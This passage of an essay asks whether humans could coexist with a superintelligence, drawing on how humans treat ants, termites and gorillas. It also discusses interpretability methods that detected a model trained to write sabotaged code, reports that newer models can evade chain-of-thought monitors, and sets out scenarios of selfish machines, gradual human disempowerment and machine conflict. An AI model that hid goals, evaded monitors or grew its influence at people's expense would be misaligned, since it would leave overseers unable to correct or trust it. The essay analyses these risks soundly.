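In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved his bishop to a sensible square in the centre. AlphaZero first moved the bishop further forward, where it provoked Black into advancing a pawn, and then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn's advance exposed Black's king, so the detour was useful even though it looks like a waste of time. Several moves later, AlphaZero could give up its queen for a knight and a bishop and have the better position. Without the pawn's advance, the same sacrifice would have lost the game. The grandmaster had missed the idea, but anyone who plays chess can follow it once somebody points it out.

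An earlier version of the paper, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), concluded that this knowledge was "ultimately not beyond human grasp". That is fair for the concepts the researchers taught, but they had selected those concepts because they could be taught. The test with the weaker program removed 97.6% of the candidates, and the comparison with human games removed 27.1% of the rest, so fewer than 2% remained. Many of the rejected patterns were probably familiar ideas or quirks of a single position. Others may have been useful but too hard to teach, and those would matter most to this question.

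Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept. It had only four players and no comparison group, so some of the gain could have come from easier puzzles, or from players learning to expect strange moves. The players were among the best in the world, yet they still missed more than half of the puzzles after their lesson. Everyone involved also knew that AlphaZero's goal was checkmate, so the study tested whether people could learn its concepts and methods, not whether they could work out its goal.

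### Reading a model's reasoning

Language models may be easier to understand than AlphaZero because they work in words. Many write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. Developers can check this text for signs that a model is doing something it shouldn't. But much of the model's computation never appears in the text, which may leave out what determined the answer.

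Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), published in July, describes a way to read some of this unwritten reasoning. A language model processes text in a series of layers, and each layer has its own pattern of internal activity. The researchers measured how a small change in that activity affects what the model is likely to write later. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, the full paper, defines the measure roughly as

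J = average of (change in final activity / change in activity at this layer)

where the average covers a thousand sample texts and all later positions in each. Applying J to the activity at any moment gives a list of words that the model is disposed to use, whether or not it ever writes them.

The researchers tested whether these patterns affect the answer. They gave Claude an unfinished sentence about the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. Claude completed it with "8", and the pattern for "spider" was active partway through, though the word appeared in neither the sentence nor the answer. When they replaced that pattern with the one for "ant", Claude's answer changed to "6".

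Anthropic's researchers also examined a model that colleagues had trained to write subtly sabotaged code. On ordinary programming requests, the words "secretly" and "fraud" appeared in its internal activity before it had written anything suspicious. An unmodified model showed no such words. This is good evidence that people can sometimes detect a hidden goal. Anthropic was testing its own models, but it reports that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind reproduced some of the findings on a model that anyone can download.

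The patterns account for less than a tenth of the model's internal activity, and the method finds only concepts that match a single item in the model's vocabulary. The second limit matters a great deal for a superintelligence, because it makes the method better suited to finding hidden goals than incomprehensible ones. The method translates activity into words people already use, so it could reveal a plan to commit fraud. But if a machine developed a concept that no human had, the method might return a few loosely related words or nothing that made sense.

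Some developments are making models' reasoning harder to read. OpenAI's September 2026 safety document for GPT-6 Astra, as quoted by Gizmodo, reports a "substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability" compared with earlier models. OpenAI also wrote that models of this class could evade its monitors under adversarial conditions, a conclusion based mostly on tests in which it told the model to try to do so. The company found no sign of reasoning hidden in innocent-looking text, and Astra broke security and safety restrictions less often than its predecessor in its tests.

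According to Fortune (2026), Astra uses looped transformers, which pass information through the same layers repeatedly so that a model can do more computation before it writes anything. Several safety researchers told the magazine that they worried less about Astra itself than that competitors would follow OpenAI and take the technique further, until nobody could read a model's reasoning at all. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs a forecasting group, urged OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, to lead work on an industry standard. Pachocki had co-written a 2025 paper that called monitoring a model's reasoning valuable but "fragile".

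Less of Astra's reasoning is written out, but this doesn't mean that the reasoning involves ideas beyond human understanding. People chose the design that caused this and could choose another, which wouldn't help if the barrier were the limits of the human brain. But a company that gives up a more efficient design may fall behind its competitors, so companies might all have to agree to build machines whose reasoning people can read.

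### Checking without understanding

People can sometimes check an answer they couldn't have found. Finding two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to 8,051 takes some effort, but anyone can confirm that 83 × 97 works. Yampolskiy gives the example of a chess machine that justifies a queen sacrifice by showing that it forces checkmate in 12 moves. If the opponent had three possible replies to each of the first 11 moves, there would be 3¹¹, or 177,147, lines to examine. Nobody could keep them all in mind, but a simple program could check every one.

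Mathematicians have accepted proofs on this basis for some time. In 1976, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough for any map, using a computer to check nearly 2,000 cases. Many mathematicians disliked the proof because it didn't show why the result was true. In October 2026, OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* presented 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, many of them with proofs in Lean, a program that accepts a proof only if each step follows by fixed rules. An expert who needed a month to understand each manuscript would take about 60 years to read them all, but a computer can check the formal proofs much faster.

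Someone still has to read the formal statement of each theorem to check that the machine has proved what people think it has, but this is usually far easier than following the proof. The remaining manuscripts have no formal proofs, and The Next Web reports in *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* that the company has warned such results could contain errors.

Nobody can write "this plan will be good for people" as a theorem. A machine could prove that a bridge design would carry a certain load, given some assumptions about steel. But whether its economic plan would leave us better off depends on what people value and how they react, so we often don't know exactly what we would be asking it to prove.

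For some practical questions, we can test a machine's advice without understanding the reasons for it. Doctors have used general anaesthetics since the 1840s, although scientists still disagree about exactly how they work. In *The bittersweet desire for intelligence*, the KAIST professor Kim Dae-shik imagines people taking medicine because a superintelligence recommends it, based on calculations they can't understand. He compares us to a dog whose vet doesn't explain the prescription. Unlike a dog, though, people could test the medicine by giving it to half of a group of volunteers and comparing how many recovered in each half.

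Trials work when we can repeat them, see the results fairly soon and recover from a mistake, so they don't help with a decision that people can make only once, such as whether to hand over control of all the world's power stations. Kim is right that we would be in a much worse position if we could no longer judge whether a recommendation about such a decision made sense.

### Knowing where not to stand

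Grace remarks that ants would gain a lot from understanding a simple warning. Similarly, we might be able to live beside a superintelligence without understanding its methods or final goal, as long as we knew which places it was about to use and what it would leave alone. Most people who live beside a railway couldn't explain how a locomotive works and don't know why each passenger is travelling, but they do need to know where the tracks are and when a train is coming.

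These warnings wouldn't need to contain difficult concepts. People need food, clean air, tolerable temperatures and somewhere to live, and we understand these needs very well. A machine could tell us how hot next summer would be even if we didn't understand what it was doing to the atmosphere. We could also measure many of the effects ourselves, which ants can't do. But a warning is useful only if it comes in time and people have somewhere else to go.

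It also has to be true. We could trust the warnings because they had always been right, but Bertrand Russell described a chicken that trusted a farmer for a similar reason. The farmer fed it every day until the day he wrung its neck. The chicken had plenty of evidence of the farmer's behavior but none of his reasons. If it had known that he wanted to eat it, it could have predicted that he would kill it.

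We could live with a superhuman machine without understanding its methods or most of its concepts, as we already do with much of our own technology. We would still need to know a little about its goals, mainly whether it gives any weight to human lives and whether it could gain by misleading us. If it is better at deceiving us than we are at examining it, we can't rely on its own answers and would need evidence that it couldn't easily fake. People have the best chance of learning how to collect that evidence while machines are still weak enough for us to check the results.

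## How humans actually treat ants, termites and other animals

One way to guess whether a superintelligence would give any weight to human lives is to look at how humans have treated less intelligent animals. The ant comparison depends on this record, but people who make the comparison rarely check the record. They tend to picture either an anthill under a bulldozer or ants that nobody bothers, and both are common.

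### Counting the animals

Ants are abundant, but this doesn't show that they have thrived beside us, because nobody counted them before people spread across the Earth. *The abundance, biomass, and distribution of ants on Earth* (Schultheiss et al., 2022) combined 489 studies and estimated that about 20 quadrillion ants are alive at any time, or roughly 2.5 million for each person. Together they weigh more than all wild birds and mammals. The true number is probably higher, because the estimate leaves out ants that live underground. The estimate exceeds earlier ones because it used a different method, so the difference isn't evidence that ant populations have grown.

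Wild mammals have fared much worse. *The global biomass of wild mammals* (Greenspoon, Krieger and colleagues, 2023) estimated what all the world's mammals weigh. The table adds a figure for ants, converted to live weight.

| Group | Live weight (million tonnes) |
|---|---|
| Livestock | 630 |
| Humans | 390 |
| Ants | 70–80 |
| Wild marine mammals | 40 |
| Wild land mammals | 20 |

The last figure, which has an uncertainty range of 13 to 38 million tonnes, comes to about 3 kilograms of wild land mammal per person. Critics who used a different method estimated 55 million tonnes. Greenspoon and several of the same researchers reject that estimate in *Reply to Santini et al.* (2024) because it implies unreasonably large populations of some species. Even the critics' estimate is only about a twentieth of the combined weight of humans and livestock.

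Our World in Data's *Almost all of the world's mammal biomass is humans and livestock* (2025) estimates that wild mammals have declined by roughly 85% over the last 100,000 years, as people spread across the planet. *Underrated past herbivore densities could lead to misoriented sustainability policies* warns that estimates for the distant past are even less certain than those for today. Ritchie (2021) of Our World in Data reports that more than 178 species of large mammal went extinct during this spread. Changes in climate probably contributed to some of these extinctions.

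Counting extinctions leaves out most of the damage. According to *The global biomass of mammals since 1850* (2025), the total weight of marine mammals has fallen by about 70% since the 1850s, but only about 2% of their species have gone extinct. If a superintelligence did the same to us, most people would be gone even though our species had survived.

There is no reliable global trend for insects. Schultheiss and colleagues mention a growing number of local studies that found alarming declines, though with some disagreement, and list habitat destruction, invasive species and climate change among the causes. In 2020, Roel van Klink and colleagues estimated that land insects at monitored sites were declining by about 9% a decade, while freshwater insects were increasing. At that rate, land insects would decline by about a quarter in 30 years. Apart from spraying pesticides, people do hardly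 any of this damage with insects in mind.

### Termites in the forest and in the house

*Termite Species Distribution and Flight Periods on Oahu, Hawaii* estimates that termites eat between 50% and 100% of all dead plant matter in the tropics, and adds that they feed many other animals and help the soil hold water. Most people who walk through a tropical forest never think about them.

When termites eat the beams of a house, the owner calls an exterminator. She needn't dislike termites any more than the people in the forest do. The termites are behaving as they do in the forest, but the wood they are eating now holds up her roof. In the terms of the ant comparison, the indifference is the same in both places, but the overlap is greater in the house.

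Most termite species never come into conflict with us. *A Review of the Evolution of Termite Control* counts 79 of the roughly 3,000 named species, less than 3%, as serious pests. Termite control and damage repair cost about $40 billion a year worldwide.

The 79 species aren't a random selection, because they eat what people build with and live where people build. We therefore can't treat 97% as the chance that an indifferent machine would leave us alone. To estimate that chance, we need to know whether humans would be in a similar position to these species.

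The $40 billion also leaves out the termites that people kill without noticing. Livestock production takes up more than a quarter of the world's land, according to *Livestock–wildlife interactions*. A farmer who wants forest land for cattle can destroy thousands of termite colonies by clearing it, without spending anything on termite control.

Greater wealth doesn't seem to have made people more tolerant of termites. *Symbiotic cellulolytic bacteria from the gut of the subterranean termite Psammotermes hypostoma* describes the tolerance for termites as "approaching zero" in countries with a high standard of living. Richer people have more valuable houses and can afford exterminators. They could also build in steel and concrete, which termites can't eat, but most homeowners with termites in the walls find it cheaper to poison them than to rebuild. A superintelligence would have many more ways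 to avoid such a conflict, but an indifferent one would make the same comparison.

### A thousand gorillas

Stuart Russell compares humans to gorillas, and mountain gorillas are one of the best examples of a stronger species deciding to save a weaker one. They live in two populations, one in the Virunga Mountains and one in and around Uganda's Bwindi forest. CGIAR's *Critically endangered mountain gorilla population grows despite threats to forest habitat* (2018) reports 242 gorillas in the Virungas in 1981, 480 in 2010 and 604 in the next census. Xinhua's *Uganda's mountain gorilla population grows amid conservation efforts* (2026) puts the total for both populations at 1,063, based on censuses in 2015 and 2018. A Ugandan official told Xinhua that preliminary results from a new census show a further increase.

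The gorillas needed more than to be left alone. *Heterogeneity in patterns of helminth infections across populations of mountain gorillas* attributes the population growth in the Virungas almost entirely to groups that are used to people. Guards follow these groups every day, vets treat sick animals, and patrols look for poachers. Robbins, Gray and colleagues (2011) called this "extreme conservation". The gorillas also attract tourists, and people who live nearby get a share of the money, which gives them a reason to put up with the animals.

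Grauer's gorilla, which lives in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and is closely related to the mountain gorilla, has fared much worse. Rhein-Zeitung's *Zahl der Berggorillas in Zentral- und Ostafrika gewachsen* (2026) reports that its numbers fell by about 60% in 20 years. It is as intelligent and as similar to us as the mountain gorilla. Senckenberg, the German research institute whose scientist led the assessment, notes that some populations stayed stable, particularly in certain forests managed by local communities. Human affection for gorillas seems to have helped them only where it led to actual protection.

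Even the success is modest. There is about one mountain gorilla for every 7.5 million people. The gorillas have little room to spread because the land around them is densely populated, and one of the biggest threats to them is disease caught from humans, including some tourists. If a superintelligence kept a thousand people alive in two guarded parks, our species would have survived, but few people would call that coexistence.

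### What helps an animal survive beside people

Overlap explains much of the difference in how humans treat forest termites and house termites, but other things, including size, also affect which animals survive. *Reconstructing the degree of mammal defaunation throughout the Caatinga* compares the medium-sized and large mammals now living at 73 sites in a dry forest region of Brazil with those that probably lived there before. The mammals' total weight at a site had fallen by about 77% on average, and the largest species had declined most. The sites with the most mammals left were in protected areas.

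Large animals need more space, are more worth hunting and usually breed slowly. The effect of slow breeding is easy to calculate. If a population multiplies by g in a year when nobody interferes, the largest share of it that people can remove every year without making it shrink is

1 − 1/g

The Virunga gorillas have increased by 3% to 4% a year under intensive care, so people could remove only about 3.4% of them each year without the population shrinking. An insect population that can grow tenfold in a year could lose 90% of its members each year and still recover. The world's human population has never grown much faster than 2% a year, so on this measure we are much closer to gorillas than to ants.

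Humans may preserve a species because it is useful, or destroy it for the same reason. There are about 630 million tonnes of livestock because people eat them. According to *Increase in wild animal consumption across Central Africa*, people in that region also ate about 1.1 million tonnes of wild animals in 2022, more than half the estimated weight of mammals in its forests in 2000. The study describes hunting of the medium-sized and large species as probably unsustainable.

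A farmer who owns a herd has a reason to keep it going, while a hunter who spares an antelope may lose it to the next hunter. Thompson describes the same difference between a secure ruler and a bandit. People also hunted whales on an industrial scale, and the 1986 moratorium came only after most of the damage was done. Being useful to humans doesn't guarantee an animal a good life, since farmers slaughter most of their animals young.

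Human affection can keep large numbers of animals alive. Our World in Data notes that all the world's dogs together weigh about as much as all wild land mammals. Tara Stoinski, who runs the Dian Fossey Gorilla Fund, told National Geographic that people love gorillas partly because gorillas resemble us, but ants lack that appeal.

Humans would score badly on several of these measures beside a superintelligence.

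| What helps animals | How humans would score |
|---|---|
| Little overlap in habitat | Badly, since we occupy the best land |
| A small body | Badly, though a machine wouldn't hunt us for meat |
| Fast reproduction | Badly |
| Usefulness | Well at first, but perhaps not for long |
| Affection | Unknown |

Competition for the same land and resources is probably the most serious risk. People live mainly on flat, well-watered land near rivers and coasts, where they have also built the ports, power lines and factories that machines would start with. There are too many of us to move to worse land. Our World in Data estimates that all land mammals weighed about 120 million tonnes in total 100,000 years ago, whereas humans alone now weigh more than three times as much. We support these numbers with fossil fuels, artificial fertiliser and high-yielding crops. A city that lost its electricity would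 soon run short of clean water and food, but an ant colony doesn't depend on a power grid. A superintelligence could therefore do us serious harm just by diverting energy or materials that our food, water and power systems need.

On the other hand, there are more than eight billion of us, living on every continent and in almost every climate. No large wild mammal is nearly as numerous or widespread. Our numbers and range would make us hard to wipe out by accident, though they wouldn't prevent enormous losses.

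### Ants we have failed to remove

Some ants are alive because people couldn't kill them all. Red imported fire ants from South America reached Alabama by ship in the 1930s. They sting people, damage crops and displace native ants. *Bugs scaring bugs* describes how a massive insecticide campaign failed to eradicate them from the United States, where they now infest more than 140 million hectares. They are five to ten times as dense there as in South America. *Prospecting for viral natural enemies of the fire ant Solenopsis invicta* puts the cost of damage and control at $6 billion a year.

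Australia has done better. *How hitchhiking by fire ants challenges efforts for their eradication in Australia* (Wylie, Wills and colleagues, 2026) reports that people have eradicated eight of the nine separate invasions there. Most of those eight were at ports. The ninth, in Brisbane, now covers more than 830,000 hectares, even though the national eradication programme has been fighting it since 2001. All four researchers work for that programme.

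*Delimiting a species' geographic range using posterior sampling and computational geometry* cites modelling that suggests the programme had nearly eradicated the Brisbane ants by 2004. But in June 2007 people found colonies at Amberley, outside the treated area, where the ants had been spreading undetected for some time. A queen and as few as ten workers in a load of soil can start a new colony, so missing a few ants can undo years of work.

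The number of ants in the world should therefore give us little comfort. The fire ants survived because they are small, hidden and quick to multiply, not because anyone chose to spare them. Humans are large, slow to reproduce and easy to find, since we live in cities that are lit at night and carry phones that transmit our location. A superintelligence might fail to find a few scattered groups of people, but they would be hiding from it rather than coexisting with it.

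A weaker party that survives because the stronger one cannot eliminate it also becomes less safe as the stronger one grows more capable. Smallpox survived among humans for many centuries before they eradicated it.

But the fire ant isn't typical. Schultheiss and colleagues count more than 15,700 named ant species and subspecies, while Wylie and colleagues refer to only 19 species generally considered truly invasive. Nobody has tried to exterminate most of the others, so their survival doesn't show that we couldn't, or that we decided to spare them. They survive because they rarely get in our way. This is better evidence that machines would leave us alone, but it depends on how much our needs would conflict with theirs. We would get in their way more than most ants get in ours.

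Ants do less well where people are most concentrated. Schultheiss and colleagues found that traps caught the fewest ants in urban green spaces, about a sixth as many as in savannas. The comparison is imperfect because heat and ground cover also affect how many ants walk into a trap. Still, people aren't usually trying to get rid of ants in these parks and gardens.

### What ants never had

Humans have some advantages, most obviously speech, that make the comparison too gloomy. A termite has no way to find out which wood belongs to somebody, and a homeowner can't warn it. People could act on a machine's warnings and tell it about harm it hadn't noticed.

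Speech would help most with accidents, which make up a large part of the record of how humans harm animals. Tourists who infect gorillas usually mean them no harm, and some would stay further away if a gorilla could ask them to. Speech helps less when the stronger party already knows about the harm and wants the land anyway. Many peoples have told invaders that they were living on the land and still lost it.

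Humans will also have made the machine, whereas ants had no part in designing humans. People can choose how to train it, test it while it is weak and start again if they don't like the result. Dogs are the closest parallel among animals. Over thousands of years, people turned wolves into animals mostly friendly to them, partly by breeding from those they could live with. This shows that humans can shape another mind to get on with them without understanding how it works. But they had many generations to do it, they could kill any animal that turned out to be dangerous, and one bad dog could never threaten everyone. The builders of a superintelligence might have much less time and fewer chances to correct a mistake.

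The third advantage is that people train present AI systems largely on human writing. If a machine picks up attitudes from this writing, it could learn some concern for us, since almost all of it assumes that human lives matter, whereas very little of it assumes the same about ants.

People put people before ants, which fits both the rule that humans matter most and the rule that one's own kind matters most. A machine trained on human writing could learn either rule. It might protect us if it learned the first, but if it learned the second, it might put machines before people and treat us as we treat other animals. Our writing would give it plenty of examples of how to justify this.

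Many people condemn cruelty to animals in writing but still eat meat from factory farms. A machine that learned from our habits might treat us no better than we treat chickens, though it might treat us better if it took our ideals more seriously than we do.

### How much one species' record can tell us

The record covers thousands of animals but only one species on the stronger side. These cases aren't independent, because the same human needs and feelings lie behind all of them. Statisticians have a standard formula for this. If n cases share an average correlation ρ, where 0 means that they are unrelated and 1 means that they are identical, they provide about as much information about the average as

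n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent cases. With 3,000 termite species and a correlation of 0.5, the result is about 2. With a correlation of 0.1, it is about 10. Nobody knows the right value of ρ, but unless it is tiny, looking at more animals adds very little. The record is therefore a poor basis for estimating the chance that a superintelligence would spare us.

How humans treat other animals is useful mainly for testing claims about what must happen, since one counterexample can refute them. People leave most ant species alone and send vets to treat gorillas, so a far more intelligent species does not always destroy less intelligent ones. People have also driven many animals to extinction without hating them, so indifference is not always harmless.

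Some of the lessons should also apply to a machine whose mind is very different from ours. Animals that breed slowly or can't hide are easier to wipe out, whoever is doing it. These are traits of the weaker party, so they would matter for us whatever the machine is like. Our treatment of animals also depends on the affection or disgust we feel, and we can't assume that a machine would feel either.

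How much two groups compete for resources depends on what each one needs. Humans have displaced other mammals largely because feeding eight billion people and their livestock takes an enormous amount of land. A machine has no use for pasture or meat, so it wouldn't compete with us the way cattle compete with antelope, but it would need electricity, metals, factories and somewhere to get rid of its heat. We would have to work out how much of the Earth that would take up, and we can't do so by studying what people have done to termites.

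## Would a peaceful coexistence last?

Machines that never attacked us, and that at first left us enough land and energy, might later leave us too little. Governments and companies could stop serving people. Machines that took more resources could crowd out those that limited themselves, people could get caught in a conflict between machines or states, and a machine's goals could change as it rewrote itself. Any of these could happen without a machine setting out to harm us.

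### Institutions that no longer need people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose control of their civilisation bit by bit. They think institutions serve people fairly well today both because people steer them deliberately, for example by voting or choosing what to buy, and because institutions need people's work, taxes and cooperation. Kulveit and colleagues suspect that this dependence protects us more than deliberate steering does, though it is easy to overlook because no economy or state has ever managed without people.

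About 60% of GDP in the United States goes to labour, and workers spend much of what they earn, so businesses have good reason to make what people want. When a firm replaces its workers with cheaper machines, its competitors have to do the same or lose customers. People also stop training for jobs they expect machines to take, which makes them easier to replace. As wages disappear, businesses earn more by serving whoever controls the machines' income.

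Governments educate people partly because they need skilled taxpayers, and they try not to enrage the whole population because soldiers and police officers can refuse orders. A government that got its revenue from taxes on AI companies and used machines as police would have less reason to educate people or avoid enraging them. Kulveit and colleagues compare it to a rentier state, which gets its income from a source such as oil and depends less on its citizens.

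*Position* (2026), a paper that proposes taxing the use of AI models, claims that most citizens of such states, including Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman, live in abject poverty. That is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, whose rulers have spent a lot of oil money on public jobs and free healthcare for citizens. But those citizens have little power to replace their rulers. The comparison suggests that people could lose influence long before their living standards fall.

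Culture could change in a similar way. An ideology that ruined everyone who held it used to die out with them, but one that machines produced and passed on to other machines could persist without human believers. *Memetic Capture* (2026) traces the trouble to culture, because that is where people form the values they use to govern the economy and the state.

The process could start with any of these changes, since each makes the others easier. A company that profits from replacing workers can spend the money on lobbying and advertising, as tobacco companies did for decades, and win rules that let it replace more. Even a remedy can make people more vulnerable. If the government taxes AI companies and pays everybody an income, people no longer need wages, but they depend on the government for that income while it no longer needs their taxes.

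*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts disempowerment as permanent only if people have lost their influence and have no realistic way to regain it. People have often regained influence through strikes and tax revolts, but these work only against someone who needs their labor or taxes.

### A falling share and a falling amount

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people stay rich but control less and less of the economy, from absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to meet basic needs. Simple compound growth shows how the first can happen without the second.

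Suppose that people own 90 units of wealth and machines own 10. Both earn 5% a year. The machines reinvest everything, while people spend three-fifths of their income on living, so their wealth grows by only 2%. After t years, the human share is

90 × 1.02ᵗ / (90 × 1.02ᵗ + 10 × 1.05ᵗ)

| Years | Human wealth | Machine wealth | Human share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | 10 | 90% |
| 50 | 242 | 115 | 68% |
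| 100 | 652 | 1,315 | 33% |
| 200 | about 4,700 | about 173,000 | 2.7% |

Machines' wealth overtakes people's after about 76 years, though nobody has taken anything from anyone. After 200 years, people are 52 times richer than they were at the start. They may be very well off if their wealth buys medicine, housing and entertainment, whose supply can grow.

Land is different because its supply is fixed. If its price rises in line with total wealth, it will cost nearly 1,800 times as much after 200 years, and people with 52 times as much money will be able to buy only about 3% as much land as before. The same applies to anything else in fixed supply, since a smaller share of it is a smaller amount. People who already own their farmland can refuse to sell, but those who rent, or who buy their food, don't have that protection. The problem would come early if machines used up the Earth's resources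 before going elsewhere.

Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, describe a similar future in which machines respect human property and both humans and machines accumulate capital, but the human share still shrinks towards nothing. They warn that human and machine economies on one planet may come into conflict over energy, land or minerals, and that capable machines might then stop respecting human property.

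If machine wealth grew by 3.5% a year instead of 5%, machines would take longer to overtake people, about 150 years. A tax could prevent it. If people took 2.7% of the machines' wealth every year and invested the proceeds, both sides' wealth would grow by 2.3% a year and the human share would stay at 90%. This would be a 54% tax on the machines' income, which is high but not unheard of. It would be difficult to collect from machines that were growing more capable every year.

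### Would people give up what they own?

The example assumes that machines own something. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on Kulveit and colleagues' argument, objects that they never explain why machines would own anything. If AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are human. Competition doesn't change this, because an owner can let machines run a business unsupervised and still keep the profits.

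*How to Count AIs* (2026) suggests one way that machines could come to own things. The owner of a company run by AI systems might find that they work better if she pays them by letting them use some of the company's assets for their own goals. Salib and Goldstein's proposal to give AI systems property rights, which they hope would keep the peace, would also let machines own things. So an arrangement that keeps the peace in the early years could slowly reduce human influence later.

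The notes also argue that even if most people lost their influence, a few would keep it. The leaders of the main AI companies and of the United States and China could ask truthful AI advisers whether they were about to lose control, and they would be few enough to agree on a response. The notes therefore offer a guess that, if machines do what their developers want, all humans losing power is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned machines.

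This is the strongest objection, but it offers most people little comfort, since they would have lost their say either way. It also depends on those leaders wanting to know the truth. The notes describe a hypothetical world of about 20 leading AI companies where customers prefer flattering machines to truthful ones, and where people start to think that if an AI wants to make paperclips, making them may be a good use of resources. Those who disapprove use AI less and start fewer companies, so they control less of the economy every year.

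Petr Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, objects that people wouldn't just watch this happen. In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), he points out that the gradual scenarios include feedback that makes matters worse but none that makes them better. They leave out political movements, conflict and people's ability to reject a technology. He is surely right that many people would resist. But resistance would be most effective while employers and governments still needed people, which is also when the losses would be smallest and easiest to ignore.

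Human ownership looks like the best safeguard, provided it is widespread. Growiec and colleagues expect that once machines can do all essential work, nearly all income will go to the owners of physical capital such as computers and robots. Ownership is already very unequal. On a scale where 0 means everyone owns the same amount and 1 means one person owns everything, they cite a figure above 0.9 for shares in American public companies. They favour universal basic capital, which gives everybody a stake in the economy's capital, and they would ban the sale of these stakes to prevent ownership from becoming concentrated again.

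*Position* argues for passing such laws before governments lose their reason to care about citizens. Norway may be an encouraging example, because it was a stable democracy before it found oil and put much of the money into a public fund without becoming a dictatorship. But Norwegians still work, pay taxes and serve in the army, so their example doesn't show that institutions would survive if citizens stopped doing these things.

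### When greedy machines outgrow restrained ones

Property laws would also have to survive competition between the machines themselves. Hendrycks (2023) argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* that evolution can happen without genes, as long as things vary, pass on their features and differ in how well they spread. AI systems meet these conditions, because companies build many designs, copy the successful ones and abandon the rest.

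Hendrycks compares a machine that must never break the law with one that must only avoid getting caught. The second can do everything the first can, and can also profit from breaking the law undetected, so it will usually earn more and companies will copy it. He expects this to favour "selfish" machines even if many developers build kind ones. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) calls a trait selfish if it expands machines' influence at people's expense, whatever the motive. By this definition, an AI is selfish if it helps engineers build a successor that is cleverer but harder to understand.

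A single exception can matter a great deal. If 999 of 1,000 equally large machines grow by 10% a year and one grows by 30%, the faster-growing one has about 0.5% of their total size after 10 years, half after 41 and 96% after 60. Machines that could build new versions of themselves in days might reach such a share much sooner.

Boudry and Friederich reply in *The Selfish Machine?* that intelligently directed evolution needn't produce selfish creatures. Dog breeders chose docile animals, and AI companies can likewise choose obedient machines, which customers want. But in *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026), Boudry calls selection a more credible danger than instrumental convergence, because we know that it produces selfish and aggressive animals and that it works in computers as well as in living things.

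The comparison with breeding is fair while people do the selecting, but customers want machines that obey them in particular. The agent that cancelled strangers' gym bookings, for example, served its user very well. A market can therefore produce machines that never harm their owners but often harm everyone else. Once machines design their successors, the result also depends on what those machines select for.

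The more a machine gives up to be kind to people, the more strongly selection works against it. A machine that spent 1% of its wealth on people every year would fall to half the size of an otherwise identical rival in about 70 years. If it spent a billionth, this would take about 700 million years. A machine that already had the rest of the solar system could leave people one small planet and hardly fall behind. But while all the machines were still on Earth, leaving us our land and power stations might mean giving up a large share of what they could use, and those that did so could fall behind.

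Thompson's model, in which people take their zinc to a less greedy machine, seems to conflict with this argument, but both can be right. Rivalry protects people when machines compete for human work or property that people can take elsewhere, but harms them when machines compete for land or energy that people are using, because the first machine to clear them away gains an advantage.

Other machines could still protect us from a greedy one if its growth also threatened them. In the example above, the other 999 could easily stop it after 10 years but probably couldn't after 60, so they would need to watch each other closely and agree on what counted as taking too much. They might not stop a machine that took only from humans. Among other institutions, Hendrycks discusses an "AI Leviathan", named after Thomas Hobbes's term for a ruler strong enough to keep the peace. Requiring every machine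 to set aside the same share of its wealth for people would also remove the disadvantage of being kind, as long as none of them could cheat.

### Bystanders in someone else's conflict

Machines strong enough to restrain each other could also go to war, and people could suffer badly without being the target. In 1946 the United States moved the 167 inhabitants of Bikini Atoll off their islands to test nuclear weapons there. It had no quarrel with them and was preparing for a conflict with somebody else, but the tests left the atoll too radioactive for them to resettle permanently.

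Rendall and colleagues describe how a race to build superintelligence could start a war between states even before any machine escaped control. Each side can count the other's planes and missiles but can't easily measure its AI, so both might expect to win. One side might not know that the other had broken into its computers. Leaders who feared losing their nuclear deterrent might fire early in a crisis, or let machines decide when to launch. Taiwan makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, so an AI race would also make a dispute over the island more dangerous.

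Rendall and colleagues give reasons to doubt that a state would attack just to stop a rival's AI programme. Most leaders still regard superintelligence as science fiction, and China and the United States both have nuclear weapons. They also see little sign that China is racing to build superintelligence, though American talk of a race could persuade it to start.

Machines might fight each other less often than states do, because they could be better at judging who would win and at making binding promises. But with more machines, there are more pairs that could fight. Three machines form three pairs, while ten form 45. A balance of power that protects us from one greedy machine could therefore increase the chance that a war between machines destroys what we need to live.

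Even a small yearly risk adds up. If a ruinous war had a 1% chance of starting each year, we would have only a 37% chance of getting through a century without one. If the risk started at 1% but fell by a twentieth every year, we would have about an 82% chance of never having one. A lasting peace therefore requires institutions that keep making war less likely, but a long peace can make people careless about building them. Rendall and colleagues think this has already happened with nuclear weapons.

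They suggest that countries share what they learn about making AI safe, even with rivals, since no country gains if another loses control of a superintelligence. During the Cold War, the United States told the Soviet Union about locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Limits on building superintelligence would go further, but each side would have to let the other check that it was complying. Rendall and colleagues add that better algorithms may eventually let people build a superintelligence with widely available hardware.

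Slower development would give countries more time to agree on such checks. Dario Amodei called for this in September 2026 in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, where he also asked for outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination within the industry and cooperation between countries. Critics of regulation, including the Trump administration, argue that a country may lose ground to its competitors if it slows down. That is a good argument against one country slowing down by itself, but a much weaker one against an agreement that also binds its competitors.

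### Machines that change their own goals

Even a machine with no rivals could become dangerous if its goals changed. Bostrom expects a machine to protect its final goal. In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) worked out when it would do so. They concluded that letting a machine rewrite itself is harmless only if it foresees the results of a change and judges them by its present goal.

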